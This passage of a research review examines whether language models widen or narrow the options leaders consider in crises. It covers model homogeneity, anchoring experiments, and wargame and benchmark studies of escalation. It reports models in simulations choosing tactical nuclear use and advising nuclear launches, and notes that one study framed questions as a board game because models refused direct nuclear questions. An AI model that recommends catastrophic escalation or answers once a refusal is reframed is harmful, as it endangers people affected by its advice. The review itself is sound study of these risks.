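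Other studies compare models with people. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted on an internet forum, and the models' stories were consistently more alike. In almost every language tested in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from 23 models resembled one another more than human annotators' answers did. A foreign ministry therefore can't assume that asking in its own language will produce a different set of options.

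It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a wider set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. These distances come from embeddings, which have the weakness that Deng and colleagues describe.

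*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, shows that the trend depends heavily on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between whole answers from different models fell by 10 per cent. When the same answers were matched sentence by sentence, they moved 9.6 per cent further apart, and this method agreed better with people's judgements of meaning. Individual models became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed. The models compared were mostly small, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

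Qiu and colleagues also measured how alike the current models' answers are. A score of 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than randomly paired answers. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning and 0.81 for sentence-level content, but only 0.12 for opening phrases. Memos from three different models could therefore propose much the same things but look like independent advice because they begin differently and use different words.

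That resemblance reduces the value of competing lists. If three agencies each have a list with a coverage of 0.5 and the lists are independent, the chance that at least one contains the best option is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If the lists are identical, the chance stays at 0.5.

### Fashionable advice and popular choices

A model that lists options may also recommend one, and models often recommend the same one. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026, Harvard Business Review) describes a test of leading models on seven business dilemmas. Whatever the company's situation, the models mostly favoured standing out over competing on a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg,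 2026) reports that the study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 15,000 simulations.

Better prompts and more detail about the company made little difference. This matters in a crisis because officials might expect a thorough intelligence briefing to steer a model away from stock answers. However, Romasanta and colleagues gave the models two options to choose between, so their experiment is better evidence of how models choose between options than of how they write them. They recommend using models to expand a leader's options and leaving the decision to people.

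*CCD-Bench* (2025) tested 17 models on questions closer to politics, using dilemmas with answers in the styles of different cultures. All 17 chose the Nordic answer more often than any other, but on average they chose it only 20 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Personalising a system may narrow choices in another way. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. They had GPT-4o choose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. An agent that knew nothing about the user chose pages that were more popular than random picks from the same pairs. An agent with a profile of the user favoured popular pages less, but its choices covered fewer topics. These effects were all small.

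A second experiment had 348 people choose films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150. The agent without a profile again chose items that were far more popular than the people's choices. The personalised agent chose less popular items than the people did, so AI agents do not always push people towards the mainstream. However, its selections covered a narrower range than those of the agent without a profile. A system with a record of a president's past decisions might similarly offer distinctive options that all suit his habits. Sorting the catalogue by an AI's recommendations barely changed what people chose for themselves, which gives some reassurance about the effect of a menu's order, though these people had time to browse the whole catalogue.

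### Long lists and good ideas

A model will list 100 actions if asked, whereas the typical student in the Oklahoma experiments stopped at about 11. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions such lists contain. GPT-4o's lists contained 48 per cent of them when limited to 10 answers, 90 per cent when limited to 50, and 94 per cent when limited to 1,000. Going beyond 50 answers therefore added little, and even the longest lists missed some valid ones. A crisis has no known set of valid answers, so nobody could tell when extending a list would stop adding much.

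Language models have produced individual ideas of respectable quality for years. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had GPT-3.5, an early model, write its own versions of start-up business plans. Investors were at least as interested in these as in plans by entrepreneurs accepted into a leading start-up programme. They also asked GPT-4 for objections to a business school's strategy, and it produced 15 reasonable ones. Evidence on originality is more mixed. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 9,198 people who scored slightly higher on average than language models on a test of naming unrelated words. In another study they cite, "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of the models' lists on the same test, which shows that good individual answers can add up to little variety.

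Simple instructions change the results, but not always as an official would want. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models drew analogies from a wider range of fields when told to be diverse. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but models from different makers still proposed similar, mostly digital solutions. D K and Hatzel had little success with instructions about what to avoid. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

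Asking a model once for a range of answers may work better than asking it many times for one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites evidence that on questions of public opinion, a model's single description of how opinions are spread is more accurate than a tally of its separate answers. A related technique, verbalized sampling, has the model list several answers with a probability for each, which can bring out unlikely ones. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, the technique did no better than a plain request for all the answers.

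### Rare options and useful ones

These experiments concern fitness products, metaphors, stories, films and business strategy. A company can try several products and keep the one that sells, so it gains from a wide spread of ideas even if most are poor. A leader in a crisis usually gets one attempt, and somebody has to sort the 990 ideas before she sees them. Deng and colleagues leave open how variety relates to feasibility and usefulness.

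A rare answer may also be nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request, the share of answers they could not assign to any single idea rose from 20 per cent to around 40 per cent. Asking a model to answer as an ink chemist may lead it to draw on less commonly used parts of what it has learned, but those parts may contain nothing helpful about missiles.

A common option can still be the right one. Naval blockades appear often in history books, so even a model limited to popular ideas would probably have listed one in October 1962. The suggestion would have added little, because Kennedy's advisers had raised a blockade on the first morning. This is the case of complete overlap in the break-even calculation.

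Counting categories can also miss the detail that makes an option acceptable. A public trade of missiles and a secret promise to remove the Jupiters later are both exchanges, so a scheme like the one for fitness products might group them together, but Kennedy's advisers treated them very differently.

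## Do people who decide with an AI consider more alternatives?

In a randomised trial of 305 MBA students at INSEAD, students listed more alternatives for a struggling company when a language model helped them. But their lists were less strategic if the model had also helped them work out what the problem was. The trial, reported in the working paper *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, is the closest experimental test found so far of whether AI widens or narrows the choices people consider, although the choices were about business.

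Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered the design in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. Every student read a short case about a company with falling profits, identified possible causes, listed all the options they could see, and picked the best one. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first worked without AI. The second identified the causes unaided, then used a language model to develop options. The third used the model both to formulate the problem, by identifying causes, and to develop options.

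Kim and colleagues planned to count the options and measure what share were strategic rather than operational. They also planned to record whether the options were mutually exclusive, and how many would have the company continue its current strategy instead of expanding or leaving the business. Two coders who did not know each student's group would make these judgements. These measures come close to distinguishing different kinds of option from versions of one kind. Mutual exclusivity matters because options that a company can carry out together are parts of one plan, not alternatives. McNamara made the blockade an alternative in this sense when he asked whether it could replace the air strike.

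"Strategic focus" most likely means the share of options that were strategic. A strategic option, such as selling a division, changes what the business is, while an operational one, such as renegotiating with a supplier, makes the existing business run better. Strategic focus fell when students used AI from problem formulation onwards, but not when they used it only for the later steps.

The share of strategic options can fall even if none of them disappear. Suppose a student working alone lists six options, four of them strategic. If AI adds four operational options, the student still has all four strategic ones, but their share drops from 67 to 40 per cent. The share would also fall if the student ended up with ten options, only two of them strategic, but in that case two strategic options would have been crowded out.

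The working paper attributes the result to a loose form of anchoring, in which the model influences how students describe the problem and that description limits where they look for solutions. If a model attributes falling profits to delivery costs, waste and weak pricing, students might look for ways to fix each of these without considering selling the company. This fits Nutt's finding that managers who began by diagnosing a problem tended to look only for remedies to it. But the researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results. No group used AI for problem formulation alone, so students who used it from the start also used it for more of the task. They may have put less thought into the options, which could also explain the result.

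Whatever the cause, officials run a similar risk when they start from an AI-written intelligence report, as they did with the Chinese ship's cargo.

### Three minutes to judge a start-up

The experiment in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (*Strategy Science*) added time pressure. Its 348 participants had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched crowdfunding videos for two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each as an investor might, and forecast which would do better. One start-up, which made a water-filter bottle, had raised its money, delivered on time and reached shops. The other, which made a charging and storage device for power sockets, had failed at all three.

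Half the participants had no time limit. The others had three minutes for each start-up, including the video, and 20 seconds for the final choice. In each half, only some participants had a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer, so a participant could cover up to 20 across the two start-ups.

| Group | Participants | Average categories covered | Correct forecasts |
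|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no AI | 87 | 4.10 | 62.07% |
| No time limit, AI | 85 | 9.42 | 65.88% |
| Time limit, no AI | 105 | 3.23 | 54.29% |
| Time limit, AI | 71 | 4.15 | 64.79% |

AI more than doubled the breadth of the lists when people had no time limit, but added less than one category when they had three minutes. Participants with AI also wrote less about each category, but they paid more attention to matters people often overlook. The share of points about something other than the customer, such as funding or operations, rose from 17 to 42 per cent without a time limit and from 13 to 30 per cent with one.

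Much of this broadening came from how the researchers set up the chatbot. They told it to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, labelled by category, and gave it the same ten categories they used to score the participants' lists. A participant could therefore get a perfect score for breadth by copying its answers. The experiment shows that people will adopt a broad list if they receive one and have time to use it, but not that a model without such instructions would offer one.

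The lists of people who used AI were also less alike, which seems to contradict the evidence that models give everyone similar ideas. The measure may explain this, because it compares how each person's list is spread across categories with the average spread for all participants. Broader lists tended to be further from that average (a correlation of 0.80). Two people who each copied the chatbot's full list would therefore both count as unusual, even though their lists were nearly identical.

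None of the differences in forecasting was statistically significant. The largest was 10.5 percentage points in favour of the AI group, under the time limit. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated here from the published figures, runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 25, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. But when the researchers repeated the test with a different pair of start-ups, AI significantly improved forecasts under the time limit.

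The timed AI group may also look better than it was, because the researchers excluded 37 per cent of its members, compared with fewer than 8 per cent in every other group. Across the experiment, most of the people they excluded had failed to do the task properly or had never used the chatbot they were given. With everyone in the timed groups included, the AI group's accuracy was 61 per cent. That figure is more relevant to a government, which can't exclude officials who run out of time while typing questions.

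People with AI felt more rushed, even when there was no time limit, and reported more information overload. Under the time limit, the average overload rating was 3.46 with AI and 2.36 without it. Their sense that the list and the decision were their own was weaker with AI (4.45, compared with 5.16 without it), and they remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. In a crisis, this weaker sense of ownership could leave an option with no one to defend it as McNamara and Thompson defended the blockade.

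The experiment gave people two options, with no way to propose a third, and measured how widely they thought about those two. It is therefore evidence about how a leader might weigh a fixed list of options, but only indirect evidence about whether AI would help her add to the list.

### Higher marks for familiar answers

Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, compared AI with a short course in causal reasoning in a trial of 1,053 first-year undergraduates at a European university. The course was a 12-question game in which students practised linking causes to effects, explaining why a link should hold, and stating what would show it to be false. Other students played a version without the teaching. The students then worked on a 45-minute business case, recommending in up to 180 words how the university could get more former students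 to know about and use its merchandise shop. Some students in each group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for the case.

Students who had neither the training nor AI received an average rating of 2.09 on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT raised the average by 0.86 points. It also increased the number of ideas in each answer by more than half a standard deviation. Style, logic, and the number and variety of ideas explain only part of the higher ratings, since a gain of 0.36 points remained after the researchers accounted for them.

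Training students to reason about causes made the ideas within each answer more varied, by about half a standard deviation, and was the only treatment that clearly made students' answers differ more from one another. ChatGPT slightly increased variety within an answer and had no detectable effect on variety between answers. Trained students still produced more diverse ideas when they could have left the work to ChatGPT, which is evidence against the fear that people with AI stop thinking for themselves.

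Yet the training did not raise ratings. The raters, master's students using a marketing rubric, gave lower marks to answers that were unusual, explained mechanisms, or said when a proposal might fail. The quality ratings in this trial therefore partly measure resemblance to standard advice. ChatGPT also brought students' answers closer to the recommendations of three people who knew the subject or the shop well. That is useful if the standard advice is right, but most of Kennedy's advisers would have rated the missile trade poorly on 27 October 1962.

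The trial is large, but Asirvatham and colleagues assigned whole classes to each condition, and with only 13 classes, differences between them could have affected the results. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or were paid by it, though their finding that ChatGPT did not increase diversity between answers runs against the company's interest.

### Fewer ideas of one's own

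Unlike the last two experiments, *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) separates the ideas people had themselves from the ideas they took from the AI. 75 students, nearly all from an informatics department, had ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste. About half could click a button for three suggestions from GPT-3.5 and copy any they liked into their own list. They had to do this at least once and could do it as often as they wanted.

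Students working alone wrote a median of five ideas. With the AI available, they wrote a median of four and ended up with seven, including those copied from the AI. The combined lists covered a median of five categories, compared with three for students working alone. The number of categories in students' own ideas did not change significantly, and neither did the rated novelty or usefulness of the best ones.

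A drop from five ideas to four suggests a crowding out of about 0.2. If the list is independent of the group's own ideas, the break-even coverage is then only 0.08 for a weak group (*h* = 0.3) and 0.23 for a strong one (*h* = 0.6), both much lower than with a crowding out of 0.6. The 0.2 estimate is shaky, though, because the effect was smaller than the study was designed to detect reliably. It also treats every lost idea as equally valuable, whereas the calculation depends on whether the best one is lost.

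Students may have written fewer ideas because they spent part of the ten minutes reading suggestions. One student described the session as more of a reading task than brainstorming. Students who asked for suggestions more often wrote fewer ideas of their own, but they may have asked because they had run out of ideas.

The students described two effects that leaders might also experience. One said that the AI had raised areas he or she had not thought about, and another said that "my thought process was being governed by the AI". Students who reported more stimulation had longer and broader combined lists, but they had not written significantly more, or more varied, ideas themselves. Similarly, a minister who says that an AI's list got her thinking may have read more ideas without coming up with more of her own.

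### Halfway to the machine's number

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring in the strict sense. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an image-analysis AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second limit.

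The experts' final estimates were about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the clock and 0.48 with it. On average, experts moved 48% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's without the clock and 54% with it.

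Suppose an intelligence officer in Johnson's fictional crisis would put the chance of a Chinese missile attack at 40 per cent, and then sees the system's forecast of 82 per cent. If she moved towards the forecast by the same shares as the pathologists did, she would settle on about 60 per cent with time to think and 63 per cent under time pressure. Seeing the forecast would raise her estimate by about 20 percentage points, and time pressure would add only about 3 more.

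Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards advice can be rational when the advice is good and independent, and that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. The experts' average error fell with AI help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under it. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some of the movement and improvement might have occurred anyway.

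The AI made experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample more accurate on average, but it caused slightly more wrong classifications than it prevented. One genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been on the right side of that threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. A leader deciding whether to launch a strike also faces a threshold, so a small shift in a probability could change the decision.

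### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different things, so the table lists their results side by side. It leaves out the effects of training and time pressure.

| Task | Participants | AI and when people used it | Effect on number | Effect on kind | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find options for a company with falling profits | 305 MBA students | Language model, either for the later steps only or from problem formulation onwards | More options | Less strategic focus if used from problem formulation | Not a primary outcome |
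| Judge two start-ups | 348 people with strategy experience | GPT-4o, while listing pros and cons | Options fixed at two | More categories of pros and cons | No significant gain in forecasts |
| Promote a university shop | 1,053 first-year students | GPT-4o, throughout the case | More ideas | Slightly more variety within answers, none detected between them | Higher ratings |
| Reduce food waste | 75 students | GPT-3.5, on request at any time | Fewer of their own, more in total | More categories in total, no significant change in their own | Higher ratings for the combined shortlist |
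| Estimate tumour cells | 28 pathology experts | Image-analysis AI, after an estimate made alone | One number | Does not apply | Smaller average error |

In every experiment that let people list options or ideas, they listed more when they used AI. Results on whether they also listed more kinds are mixed, partly because the researchers compared different lists. AI can broaden one person's list while making the lists across a group more alike. The food-waste study found that individual lists became broader, but it did not pool everyone's ideas to check whether the lists became more alike.

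The effect also depends on how much of the work people leave to the AI. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and varied only how the language model helped. When the model rewrote people's ideas, quality rose substantially, but the ideas became less diverse and people felt less ownership. When the model asked questions and left the thinking to the person, quality also rose, and diversity held steady or increased. A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on new products, supported the findings. A language model can therefore narrow or widen a group's ideas depending on how people use it, which may explain why the INSEAD students lost strategic focus in one arrangement and kept it in another.

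The amount of text probably also matters. The start-up chatbot produced up to 20 labelled points at once, and its users felt overloaded. The food-waste tool gave three ideas of at most 20 words each, and only on request. Its users reported no more mental strain than students working alone.

### From students to heads of government

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, working alone on low-stakes problems. None faced an opponent who would react to their choice. The studies also compared people using AI with people who had no help, whereas a president without AI still has advisers. Some of what AI adds to a lone person's list might also come from a second person, as in the Oklahoma parking experiments.

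Experience may make leaders less dependent on AI, since the more experienced pathologists moved less towards its estimates. But their experience, like that of Klein's fire commanders, came from repeating the same task many times, which presidents cannot do with nuclear crises. The advisers who know the adversary or the region best may be less dependent on AI than the leader who decides.

The nearest evidence on military decision makers comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may be the reason, but people who choose West Point also differ from others in many ways,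 and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. The cadets were also judging one target, so the result does not show whether they would notice an option missing from a list.

Soldiers can also err by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down. A leader who dismisses an AI's list without reading it prevents the list from narrowing their choices, but also misses any good option that only the AI had listed.

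These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and other models of that period, and current models are far more capable. Better models should produce more complete lists, but people may also check those lists less. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for option lists, officials will be least likely to look for a missing option when the model has worked well in every earlier crisis.

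## Do language models reach for de-escalation in simulated crises?

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports 21 games of a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models played national leaders. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but never made any. The games are only weak evidence that a model would leave concessions off a list of options in a crisis or advise against them, because the rules put players who conceded at a disadvantage and did not allow a bargain.

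### Thirty options, eight of them unused

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One side led a power with better technology and a larger nuclear arsenal, and the other led a power with a much bigger army. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time.

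The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models received a description of each option but not the number that ranked it.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Mildest | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving ground | 8 | Symbolic gestures of restraint | Unconditional withdrawal with reparations |
| Status quo | 1 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis | (same) |
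| Diplomatic and economic pressure | 4 | Formal protests | Comprehensive sanctions |
| Conventional force | 7 | Large exercises | All-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threats and use | 10 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | Attack on the capital and population centres |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets. In the one exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Models sometimes reduced the violence but never conceded anything. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return its forces to where they had started, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

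The 95 per cent is a share of games, and most decisions were much milder. Before the last turn of each game, models chose tactical nuclear use or a more severe action 28 times, out of about 650 choices in all. Some nuclear use may also have been unintended, because the simulation included random accidents that moved an action up the escalation ladder, and 86 per cent of games had at least one. Accidents twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war after it had chosen a less severe action. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and Claude never chose it.

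GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, its reasoning before the deadline was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. A test without a deadline could therefore make a model look more restrained than it would be in a real crisis.

### What the rules rewarded

After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made a concession while its opponent stood firm therefore lost territory. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models could not strike a bargain that left both better off, like the 1962 missile trade. Models could offer terms in their public statements, but the closest they could come to carrying out a deal was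 for both to pull back in the same turn.

The ladder also had no blockade, mediator or secret assurance. If its 30 options are sorted into six kinds (concessions, the status quo, diplomatic pressure, economic pressure, conventional force and nuclear weapons), they are spread unevenly enough that the effective number of kinds is about 4. All eight concessions were one-sided, so the game did not test whether a model would choose to trade concessions.

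Some of the briefings also pushed the models towards escalation. One warned that backing down would set off a wave of defections among allies. Another described an opponent preparing a nuclear attack and told the player that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that escalated in that scenario was partly following the briefing.

Payne answers a related objection, that he had primed the models by basing the two powers on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. He points out that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings, so the setting cannot have dictated their choices. This is a good reply where the models differed, but it is less convincing on concessions, because no model made any, and a result common to all the models could come from the rules they shared. No people played the same game, so nobody knows whether human players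 would have made concessions more often.

### Advising a leader instead of playing one

Payne's models acted as leaders, whereas a model that writes an option list advises a leader. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models act as strategic adviser to Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons in a contest over a fictional resource. The models advised on the last of ten rounds, when launching would guarantee victory with no risk of retaliation. In one version, Alpha was already certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English-language runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

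Acting as an adviser evidently does not make every model cautious. But Touchent told the models in the request that their leadership expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or suffering. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

The language a model reasoned in also mattered. When the request was in English, Sonnet recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and in 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included moral objections to a launch, which were not in the request. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language, so a foreign ministry can't rely on switching the reasoning language to make a model more careful.

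A much larger test produced milder advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about how far to escalate. In those 76, the models recommended one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Of the eight models, ERNIE recommended the two nuclear responses least often, in 8 per cent of answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent, though nearly all of GLM's were threats. Both are Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

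Some of the gap between these figures and Payne's 95 per cent arises because his models decided many times in each game. If two players each had a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, the chance that at least one would do so within 15 turns would be 1 − 0.981³⁰, or about 44 per cent. This assumes the decisions are independent, which they would not be in a crisis. The rest of the gap probably reflects different rules, briefings and models.

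The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the responses, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Two officials who ask the same model the same question could get different recommendations, each backed by a confident explanation. The advice varied by country too, and seven of the eight models chose the nuclear responses most often when they were advising North Korea.

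### When a middle option appears

An earlier benchmark by the same team shows how much a model's advice can depend on the options it is given. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), 100 each on escalation, intervention abroad, international cooperation and alliances. They produced 66,473 questions by putting different countries into the same scenarios, and tested seven models. The 2026 version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3, which was one of the more escalatory models.

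Some of the questions have two possible responses and others have three. In a two-response question about escalation, the state either uses force or doesn't. For example, a country that considers a border treaty unfair can accept it or rush troops into the disputed area. The three-response version adds a middle option, which is to threaten or display force.

CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* found that when models chose between two responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force in about 17 per cent of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in about 45 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also looked escalatory on these questions, but when it had a third response, it mostly chose to threaten force. On questions about intervention, every model chose a large intervention less often when a smaller one was available, but adding the smaller one usually made models choose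 to stay out less often too.

This resembles the compromise effect in shoppers, although the comparison is rough because the three-response set covers only about half as many escalation scenarios. The resemblance suggests that the staff trick Kissinger described, putting the favoured option in the middle, might work on a model too. An official who wants a model to endorse a show of force could ask it to choose between that, an invasion and doing nothing.

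The models gave different advice to different countries. On escalation questions with two possible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the pattern to the models' training text. The pattern largely remained when Jensen and colleagues compared only scenarios that all five countries shared.

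The benchmark's categories don't distinguish good advice from bad. They count a blockade as a use of force, along with an attack or a declaration of war. A model that recommended Kennedy's blockade would therefore have counted as no less escalatory than one that recommended bombing Cuba.

### Six models and a class of students

Unlike these tests, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) had human players for comparison, because it used four simulations that students at American universities had already played. The simulations were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students ran one country or organisation, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action from separate lists of three to six options. Six models then received the same briefings and lists.

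In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 54 per cent (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, close to the 17 to 33 per cent expected from picking at random from lists of three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues think the models adapted their strategies differently from people as the situation grew more complicated. A simpler possible explanation is that the models disagreed with the students because they had no first-round results to respond to. The students learned and discussed those results before the second round, while the researchers' prompt asked the models for both rounds at once.

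Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, but this was not necessarily escalation, because the scale measures how big a step is, whether hostile or conciliatory. On the American list for the Taiwan simulation, the instructors rated lifting all trade restrictions on Chinese goods as high in severity, the same rating they gave military operations against China.

The models most often justified their choices by appealing to stability and de-escalation, the main argument in about a third of their explanations. The format encouraged this, since every player had to take a diplomatic action in every round. In the first round of the Taiwan simulation, the students playing the United States proposed a summit, and ChatGPT and Gemini chose a phone call with Chinese officials. Payne's models, by contrast, could take only one action per turn, so a diplomatic move meant giving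 up a military one. Letting a leader combine the two, as Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba while negotiating, may encourage diplomacy more than changing the model would.

### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

Much of this research grew out of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run of its wargame, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear strikes. None of the five models tested de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes. In the game without an initial conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4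 that had not been trained on human feedback.

The study's escalation score gives −2 points for a de-escalating action, 4 for military posturing and 60 for a nuclear strike. One act of posturing therefore cancels out two de-escalating actions, and a nation can get a high score without attacking anyone. GPT-4 averaged almost 10 points in the game without an initial conflict, although it never took a violent action there.

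Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from a field whose literature covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model's option lists could also describe ways to escalate in more detail than ways to de-escalate.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the wargame and showed that a user with no technical training could make it much less violent. The two changes were lowering the model's temperature, which makes its choices less random, and adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. In the most effective version, the model had to write private notes about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before it acted.

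| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | none |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on balancing goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had little effect, but making it write about de-escalation before acting had a large effect. Nuclear strikes, already rare, disappeared in the games where it did this. Nations still escalated somewhat over the two weeks in every version.

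The two changes could have different effects on an option list. A low temperature makes a model keep to its most likely choices, which may remove rare good ideas along with rare reckless ones. Asking for de-escalation strategies adds them to what the model searches for, but only if an official thinks to ask. The game also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a country that gave everything away would have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. Larger models may produce different results.

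### Choosing options and inventing them

In all the tests so far, the researchers wrote the options and the model chose among them. These tests measure which listed options a model prefers, not whether it can think of others. A model that never picks surrender from Payne's ladder might still suggest a secret exchange if asked to write its own options. Another might pick a peaceful option whenever one is listed but never propose one. Jensen and colleagues recognise this problem in their nuclear benchmark and advise researchers to check whether fixed options exclude answers that models would otherwise give.

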